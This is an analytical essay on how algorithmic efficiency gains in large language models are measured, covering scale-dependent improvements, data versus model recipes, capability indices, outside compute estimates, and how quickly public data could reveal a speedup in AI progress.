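*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) divides known improvements into two groups. Compute-independent improvements help about equally at every compute budget, while compute-dependent ones help little or not at all at a small budget and a lot at a large one. From published results, the paper estimates gains of 20 to 50× for the Transformer and 7 to 11× for mixture-of-experts models, and classifies both as compute-dependent. It classifies rotary encoding and layer normalization, at about 1.7× each, as compute-independent.

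They then tested five improvements on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. The compute-dependent ones were multi-query and sparse attention, which simplify the attention mechanism to save memory or computation. A value below 1 in the table means the improvement made training less efficient.

| Improvement | Group | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
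| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues draw a useful distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods, but their test of it is weak. They see support for it because the compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model. But the gains from the supposedly independent methods shrank, and their combined gain fell by almost half, which suggests that they depend on scale too, in the opposite direction. Two model sizes that differ by about a factor of two can't establish a trend either way. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the study's own definition should give a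 gain of at least 1.

FlashAttention, the fifth improvement, rearranges the attention calculation so that a chip spends less time moving data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without changing the number of operations. It therefore raises utilization, which counts as physical compute, so its gain in algorithmic efficiency is about 1×.

Evidence on mixture-of-experts models also suggests that more than two innovations depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2× gain from these models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but the gain grows with compute in both studies.

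### Better data or better models?

The MIT experiments held the training text fixed, so they could not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han measured those gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which the Dwarkesh Podcast published in September 2026. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

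Loss on different datasets isn't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At the largest budget, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. If the two separate gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 dataset would be 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, so the two numbers can't be read as shares of one total. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. But effects that add up in test scores can still overlap in compute, as those of the four Transformer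 components did. The experiment supports the claim that data mattered more than model design at this scale, but not a precise ratio between them.

The results also depend on the choice of test. A filter that selects educational text will help on school-style questions, while different data would help on a coding benchmark. The Pile, a large dataset from 2020 with many scientific papers, patents and court opinions, did worse here than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the true uncertainty about the model recipes to be larger than their error bars show.

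It is unclear whether the data advantage carries over to large models. Patel and Han argue that it may shrink. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small budgets, but using none worked best at large ones. Model research may be worth more at the frontier than these figures suggest, because much of it went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't benefit small runs.

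Gains from data count towards algorithmic efficiency, so the finding doesn't change the split between hardware and software. But it does mean that a monitor should look at training data as well as model design. Two companies could use the same design and the same number of operations and still get very different models, and an inspector who examined only the design couldn't explain the difference.

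### How far the lines can be extended

According to Epoch AI, the first version of the MIT experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, to draw conclusions about models trained with 10²³ FLOP, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. An LSTM would need about 1,300 times the compute of a well-balanced 2023 Transformer to match it, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the fitted line for LSTMs has to hold for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest one trained in the experiments.

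A small error in slope produces a very large error in the total over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, and got results from 485× to 35,860×. Ho and colleagues' 22,000× lies inside that range, but so does a figure 45 times smaller. The experiments therefore can't confirm the regression.

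Errors of that size are possible even though the statistical fits are tight, because each exponent also depends on how well the researchers tuned the design. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The training text also affects the exponents. Another group's replication gave Transformers exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, in line with the MIT result, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data and a different way of dividing the text into pieces.

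The steeper slope is better established, since it appears within the range the team tested. The two scale-dependent changes also supplied most of the total under every variation of the exponents. The Transformer's advantage probably does grow with compute, and a few large changes probably outweigh many small ones. The exact factor at the frontier is still a guess, and only much larger experiments would narrow it.

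Scale dependence cannot explain gains made without much extra training compute, such as those Ho described in early 2026. The experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success. However, Forethought found no conclusive measurements of this.

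### When hardware growth looks like software progress

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example that should worry monitors. In it, developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time, and invent nothing new. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

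A monitor who used the LSTM as a fixed reference could therefore mistake a hardware boom for software-led acceleration. With the exponents above, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 1.7× a year if training compute grows 4× a year, and 2.6× a year if compute grows 12× a year. A jump from the first rate to the second would make software progress seem to speed up sharply, although nobody had improved the software. A chip shortage would cause the reverse error, making algorithmic progress seem to slow even if researchers were as productive as before.

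The size of the error depends on how old the reference is. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that it is probably small in the companies' own figures, because they compare new methods with recent ones. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. If it instead runs the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget, matching the result with the 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the gain is 2.5×.

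The MIT exponents suggest that he is right about the order of magnitude. Even if a new method improved on last year's as steeply as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, tripling the budget would inflate its measured gain by only about 1.5×. Over ten years and a million-fold increase in compute, the same slope would inflate the gain by about 200×. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison at the older budget as well. For a government, both numbers would be more useful than either alone, because their difference shows how much of the reported gain depended on the larger budget.

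Scale dependence also affects how long a limit on training compute stays effective. Using an earlier version of the MIT figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 under actual compute growth with a 155-fold gain for a developer held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second, where most of the gain came from the one-time switch to Transformers. On these figures, a fixed limit would weaken more slowly than the usual 3× a year implies, though it would not hold indefinitely. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, expects chip restrictions to slow the discovery of the largest improvements while smaller ones continue to accumulate.

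Patel and Han's joint gain of 1.57× a year gives a rough idea of that slower pace. At that rate, a developer under a cap would become about four times as efficient in three years, compared with 27 times at 3× a year. But Patel and Han's experiment covers only public recipes, filtered web text and pretraining. A developer that could also learn from a larger model's outputs would probably gain more.

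## Estimating algorithmic progress in closed models from outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the methods and training compute of their leading models secret, so outsiders can't retrain these models or put exact figures for them into a regression. They can still test how capable a model is and estimate how much compute its developer used. If the model improves on an earlier one by more than the extra compute would explain, they attribute the rest to algorithms. This residual, as economists call it, includes the effects of better data and post-training, as well as any errors in the estimates of capability and compute.

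### One scale for models that took different tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, so neither test could measure the gap between the two models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses the method that Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which adapts item response theory, a branch of statistics for comparing people who sat different exams. Each model gets an ability M. Each benchmark gets a difficulty T and a slope s, and the predicted score is

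score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (M − T)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit stronger scores 73% and a model two units stronger scores 88%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

The researchers fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The fit determines only differences in ability, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5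 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

The public ECI uses the same method with larger numbers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page showed GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. A single score hides such differences, so part of an apparent jump in ability may come from the choice of benchmarks. The scores also have wide ranges. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the open model gpt-oss-120b at 139.6, with a range from 134.5 to 142.7.

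### From ability to efficiency

The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, which lets the researchers bring those in afterwards. They assume that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

M = k · ln C + q

Here k is how much ability a developer gains from more compute, and q is the quality of the developer's methods. If q rises by Δq in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δq/k).

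To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes built with the same methods and data. They found enough information for three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models. They then used k to calculate q for other models and measured how fast q rose at the frontier. With the average k of 0.168, q rose 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

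| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A smaller k means that added compute raises ability less, so more of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the other two, and they trust its result less. The method also applies a slope from Meta's models to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose own slopes outsiders can't measure.

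Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 0.22 and an efficiency gain of only 2.7× a year. But later models usually have both more compute and better methods, so this k attributes some of the algorithmic progress to compute. At the other extreme is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different capability index and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each score. Its headline figure is a weighted average of the trends at different scores, with weights the author chose by judgement.

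This spread matters for forecasts of software-led acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* simulates AI research with no new hardware or researchers, and finds that it speeds itself up in 49% of simulations. The share is 0% among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

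### Where compute estimates come from

Outsiders have to infer from indirect evidence how many chips a closed model was trained on, how long the training ran, how large the model is and how much text went into training.

Outsiders can estimate the number of chips at a site from its electric power. Epoch AI estimates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the power of its chips by 1.82 for the rest of the servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, and outsiders can use the same factors in reverse. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with these overheads, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that for 90 days, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The total falls to 1.1 × 10²⁶ with 60 days at 30% and rises to 3.8 × 10²⁶ with 120 days at 50%. Even this range assumes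 that the outsider knows the type of chip and that the whole site worked on one model.

Model size is harder to determine. Outsiders can estimate what size would fit on the chips that serve the model. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* used the memory of Google's newest chips to guess that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters, with perhaps 800 billion active for each token. Prices give another clue, since larger models cost more to run, but a price also includes a profit margin. Estimating training compute also requires knowing the amount of training data. With 800 billion active parameters, training on 50 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training on 200 trillion takes about 10²⁷.

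Company-wide figures set an upper limit on what went into any one model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents similar estimates for five developers. These totals combine research, training and serving customers, so they don't show each model's share.

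When all other methods fail, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates are useful for judging whether a model exceeds a legal threshold, but they can't be used to measure efficiency because they already assume a relationship between scores and compute. Epoch AI marks them in its database and tells users to exclude them from studies of that relationship.

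### Which 2026 models have a usable estimate?

Epoch AI's three confidence grades mean that an estimate is probably within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the truth, at 90% confidence. To measure progress, an outsider has to compare two models, and the errors combine. If they are independent, the ratio between the two compute figures is uncertain by the following factors:

| Error in each estimate | Error in the ratio | Error per year if the models are five years apart |
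|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.7× | 1.4× |
| 10× | 26× | 1.9× |
| 31× | 130× | 2.6× |

Poor estimates can therefore still support a rough long-run trend. But for two models released a year apart, even the best-graded estimates leave an error larger than the 3× efficiency gain often cited for one year.

No leading closed model of 2026 appears to have a public estimate in the best grade. The available figures are guesses based on company-wide computing capacity and likely model size. For example, the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 as well". Since this figure could apply to either company's model, it can't be used to tell which company has the better methods.

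Open-weight models are easier to study because anyone who downloads one can count its parameters, but they trail the best closed models. The difficulty of measuring closed models also limits any count of models above a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate.

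### Errors in compute become errors in efficiency

Suppose a new model improves on last year's by as much as a 24-fold increase in effective compute would allow. If the developer used 8 times as much physical compute, efficiency grew 3×. An outsider who thinks the developer used only 4 times as much would conclude that efficiency grew 6×. Underestimating the growth in compute by a factor of 2 makes the outsider overestimate the growth in efficiency by the same factor.

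An error in k distorts the estimate more, because it changes the 24× figure for effective compute. Suppose the true k is 0.168 but the outsider uses Llama 3.1's value of 0.12. The same gain in ability then seems to need an increase in effective compute of 24^(0.168/0.12), or about 86×. Even with the correct figure of 8× for physical compute, the outsider would conclude that efficiency grew almost 11×, when it grew 3×.

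Neither mistake would show up in the benchmark results. A government relying on this method could announce a software breakthrough when the gains came from newly delivered chips, or miss a real breakthrough because it had overestimated the hardware.

### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the index, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead.

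The size of the jump is uncertain. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and different tests would have given a different score. Anthropic estimated that its rate of progress had risen 1.86- to 4.3-fold, depending on where it split the trend, and said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. The trend line also leaves out models that Anthropic never released, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined.

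How much extra compute would explain 5.8 points? On the public scale, the frontier's gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 26 times more effective compute each year, if k is 0.168. If a year on Anthropic's line is worth about the same, five months' progress is worth a factor of about 4. The three Llama families give factors between 3 and 7. A factor of 4 could have come from hardware, algorithms or both:

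| Mythos Preview's training compute | Its algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| On Anthropic's earlier trend | 4× above trend |
| 2× above trend | 2× above trend |
| 4× above trend | On trend |
| 10× above trend | 2.5× below trend |

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used Anthropic's total supply of compute to guess that the company had trained the model with around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict for a frontier model in 2026. But the table depends on Anthropic's own trend, and calculating that also requires the compute of its earlier models, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the guess could be off by a factor of 10 in either direction, it is consistent with every row of the table.

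Anthropic's next releases are the best outside evidence that size mattered. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. Opus 4.8 followed in May, and Anthropic (2026) reported that it did not surpass Mythos Preview either. If a new method had produced the whole jump, it should soon have improved the Opus models too.

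This evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic may have finished most of the work on Opus 4.7 before the new methods were ready. It may also have used Mythos Preview's outputs to train the smaller model, in which case Opus 4.7 would have fallen below the line without them. Some methods also save more compute in larger training runs, as the Transformer did compared with the LSTM, and outside monitors would find it hard to distinguish such a method from an effect of size.

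Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI models. It gave outside reviewers more detail, which it withheld from the public as sensitive. The company's conclusion is evidence against the idea that AI systems had begun to drive its progress. But it doesn't show how much of the gains came from hardware and how much from algorithms, because human researchers also work out how to train larger models. Model size probably explains a good part of the jump, but outsiders can't tell whether it explains a third of it or nearly all.

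### Falling prices as a cross-check

Outside monitors can use prices to measure efficiency without knowing training compute. If the cost of running a model that gets a given score falls each year, better methods may be part of the reason. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to collect price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the amount of text each model read and wrote during a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. The total cost matters because reasoning models can be cheap per word but write many more words.

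The researchers kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. They then looked at open-weight models alone. Any company can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware prices, which they put at 30% a year.

| Benchmark | Price fall per year, all models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after hardware |
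|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms made a given level of performance about 3× cheaper a year.

That estimate depends on the hardware figure. Epoch AI's newer data show the chips' performance per dollar nearly doubling each year from mid-2024, which covers most of the study's period. If operators' costs fell that fast, only about 2.3× a year would be left for algorithms. Operators also kept using older chips, so the true number is probably between 2.3× and 3×. The estimate depends even more on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the gain on GPQA Diamond disappeared,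 and efficiency appeared to fall by 15% a year. They argue that many of those models were built for other goals, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the 3× figure measures progress among the best-value models, not across the whole field.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this price-based estimate, a halving time of seven and a half months, beside Epoch AI's older estimate of eight months and Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which is a halving time of six months. But the price study measures the cost of running a model, and the other two estimates concern training. Training a small model on far more text than usual makes it cheaper to run but doesn't save training compute. The close match is therefore only weak support for any of the three numbers.

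### An old model and a new one with the same compute

The other cross-check is Ho's comparison, in his essay for Epoch AI, of GPT-3 from 2020 with gpt-oss-20b from 2025. It doesn't rely on prices, and it avoids most of the problems with compute because OpenAI trained both models with about the same amount. The newer model scored higher on the MMLU exam, and Ho estimated how much compute the older approach would have needed to match it. He based this on how MMLU scores had risen with pretraining compute among OpenAI's earlier models that did not reason before answering. He estimated an efficiency gain of 2 to 5× a year.

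Over five years, a gain of 2× a year compounds to 32×, and 5× a year to about 3,100×. Despite this wide range, the result is useful because it shows that large gains happened without more training compute. Even the low end is hard to explain as an error in the compute estimates for two models that used about the same amount.

The comparison has its own problems, all of which would make the measured gain too high. Unlike GPT-3, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from extra computation during the test. OpenAI may also have trained it partly on text from larger models. And MMLU dates from 2020, so developers have had years to collect training data that resembles it.

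### Why the estimates probably run high

**Distillation** means training a model on a larger model's outputs, which hides the compute used to train the larger one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models known to be distilled. Adding them back lowered its central estimate of algorithmic progress only from 6× to 5× a year, which is reassuring. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and the paper says OpenAI may have partly distilled even o3, a frontier model when it was released, from GPT-4.5. The paper also suggests that many recent models were trained on synthetic text, and the compute used to generate that text hasn't been reported.

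**Reinforcement learning** once used too little compute to affect these estimates. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 made it worthwhile to use much more compute for post-training, and they let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. An outsider who counts only pretraining compute would therefore see a tenfold efficiency gain, however much compute reinforcement learning used. If a developer now uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, that outsider understates total compute by half and overstates efficiency by a factor of 2. The error grows with post-training's share of compute, so it can look like algorithmic progress is speeding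 up.

**Inference spending**, the computation a model uses to answer, raises scores without appearing in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3× and 18× a year. Among the best-value models, holding this cost fixed reduced the rate of improvement by roughly half on GPQA Diamond and by less than a fifth on the mathematics test. It made no difference among the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but that sample is too small to show much. Counting gains from inference as algorithmic progress is partly right, since a model has to learn to use extra thinking time well. But an outsider who compares a new model at its highest setting with an old one that answers immediately will credit training methods with gains that come from extra computation the user pays for.

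**Tuning to benchmarks** raises scores more than real ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared tests on which AI companies had published results with tests on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That is less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace, but with their average k it corresponds to a factor of 2 in effective compute. The trend would be unaffected if developers tuned their models by the same amount every year, but a developer that started tuning by this much this year would seem to have doubled its efficiency.

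## How soon a speedup would show in public data

A single model can land above the trend for many reasons, as Mythos Preview did, and the next release may fall back to the line. A lasting increase in the slope is better evidence that AI progress has sped up. This has happened at least once, in 2024, when the pace roughly doubled around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Outside analysts needed more than a year of further releases to establish that change.

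### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The time horizon is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Taking its logarithm makes steady doubling appear as a straight line.

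The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, which means a constant pace. Another allowed a bend, and a third gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines. The other five could grow steeper over time, and the most extreme reached infinity at a finite date. To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the earliest AI models, measured how well it predicted later ones, then added one more data point and repeated the process. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. This is a fairer test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

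On three of the four measures, the separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several steepening curves also predicted well, so the researchers could not tell from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating. They also had the advantage of knowing, by 2026, that reasoning models should have a separate line, which a monitor in September 2024 would have had to guess.

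In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the ECI trend at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The 14-point figure comes from the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release between September 2024 and June 2026. In September 2024, where the two trend lines overlap, the reasoning line is about 4.7 points higher, which is roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

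That jump helps to explain why an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speedup to before OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. The analysis fitted a line with one bend to the ECI and found that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a speedup of between 1.3 and 3.1 times. The best date for the bend was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Because the two segments had to meet, the line could fit a sudden jump only by bending before it. If we extend the newer, separate lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the reasoning models appeared. A monitor who took the April date literally would have looked for the cause among the wrong models.

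### The measure that showed no break

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a real break in the trend could easily have gone undetected.

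*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the scores into time horizons and finds that they doubled about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In its published figures, the horizon more than tripled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1-preview three months later, then doubled about every six and a half months, no faster than before the jump. However, GPT-4's uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the pace before the jump is very uncertain.

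The three measures that did show a break are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be, because they cover many of the same models and the mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI. They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

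It was also unclear from the break how much of the speedup came from algorithms. Within a few months, developers had started using more reinforcement learning, training models to reason in writing, and using more computation for each answer. All three changes increased compute use, and the first two also needed new methods.

### Testing an alarm on invented data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly a monitor could notice a speedup by simulating one of known date and size. The simulated models' abilities rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. Benchmarks grew harder at a constant rate throughout. In one example, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was scored on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers discarded scores near 0 or 100%, added random noise, and calculated abilities from the remaining scores as they would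 for real models.

The alarm fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, without knowing the true date of the speedup. It went off if the slope increased by more than a set ratio after the bend. With moderate noise and every model speeding up, it detected a doubling of speed within two to three months. Larger speedups were detected only slightly sooner. Noise mattered most: raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did.

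The alarm also went off in 38% of the simulations with no speedup, a rate that ranged from 14 to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a government thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the alarm never misses a doubling, then hearing the alarm should raise that estimate to only 23%. The short delay and the false alarms probably have the same cause, because a rule that reacts to two or three months of data will often react to noise. The researchers recommend using the alarm only to select cases for further investigation.

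Real data did not trigger the alarm. The researchers found a bend in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio was 1.95, just short of the 2 they required. They released these results in December 2025, 15 months after o1-preview.

The acceleration had looked modest to people following it closely. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He concluded progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. He wrote this eleven months into a period that Epoch AI now describes as more than twice as fast on the ECI.

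### How many models a new trend needs

A short calculation gives a sense of the delays. Suppose a monitor knows the old ECI trend exactly and also knows the date on which it may have changed. After that date, the monitor fits a new line to n models spread evenly over T years. If each score has random noise of σ points, the standard error of the new slope, meaning its typical distance from the true one, is about

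standard error = σ / √(n · T² / 12)

With 12 models a year and noise of 2 points, n is 12T and the standard error is 2 / T^1.5 points per year. Two points is realistic for new models, since Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The standard error falls from 5.7 points per year after six months to 2 after one year and 0.7 after two.

Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year and the monitor raises an alarm when the new slope is two standard errors above it. If the rate of progress doubles to 28 points a year, the true difference between the slopes is 2.5 standard errors after six months. If the rate rises by 20%, to 16.8 points a year, the difference takes 15 months to reach two standard errors. With a steeper old trend of 16.6 points a year, the difference after a doubling would be nearly three standard errors at six months, and a 20% rise would take about 14 months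 to reach two standard errors.

When the expected change in slope reaches two standard errors, the chance of an alarm is only 50%, because noise is as likely to lower the measured slope as to raise it. Reaching an 80% chance takes longer. The last column uses the actual rate at which reasoning models have set ECI records, about 7.5 a year.

| True speedup | Even odds of an alarm, 12 models a year | 80% odds, 12 models a year | 80% odds, 7.5 models a year |
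|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| 1.5× | 8 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 1.2× | 15 months | 19 months | 22 months |

Real monitors would usually need longer. They don't know the break date, and if they test many candidate dates, the best-fitting one will seem to show a change even in data without one. They also have to estimate the old slope, and that estimate has its own error. A one-off jump like the one in 2024 can also look like a steeper slope for months.

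Errors can also repeat from model to model. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, and its successive versions probably share much of their training and many of their strengths on particular tests. If the models came in pairs that shared the same error, the monitor would have only half as much information and would wait about 26% longer. Because OpenAI has set most of the records, a speedup at Google or Anthropic would not change the record until that company overtook OpenAI. The delay also grows by however long a company uses a model internally before releasing it.

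A few months of public data can establish little, as the record for 2026 shows. A line through the seven models that set records between October 2025 and June 2026 rises about 18 points a year, 30% faster than the trend since 2024, but the difference is little more than one standard error (3.4 points). The first of those models was also unusually weak for its date, which makes the line steeper. GPT-6 Astra later scored 166, almost exactly what the earlier trend predicts for a record in September. No new break is visible in this series, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

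### The newest models are the hardest to measure

The calculation assumes the same noise in every model's score, but a monitor depends most on the latest models, whose scores are the least certain. METR's time horizon is the clearest example. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do so many of METR's tasks that few were left to show its limits. At a doubling time of 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, that interval covers almost eleven months of progress.

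David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The newsletter Understanding AI quoted him in April 2026 and concluded that nobody could tell whether the latest apparent acceleration was real.

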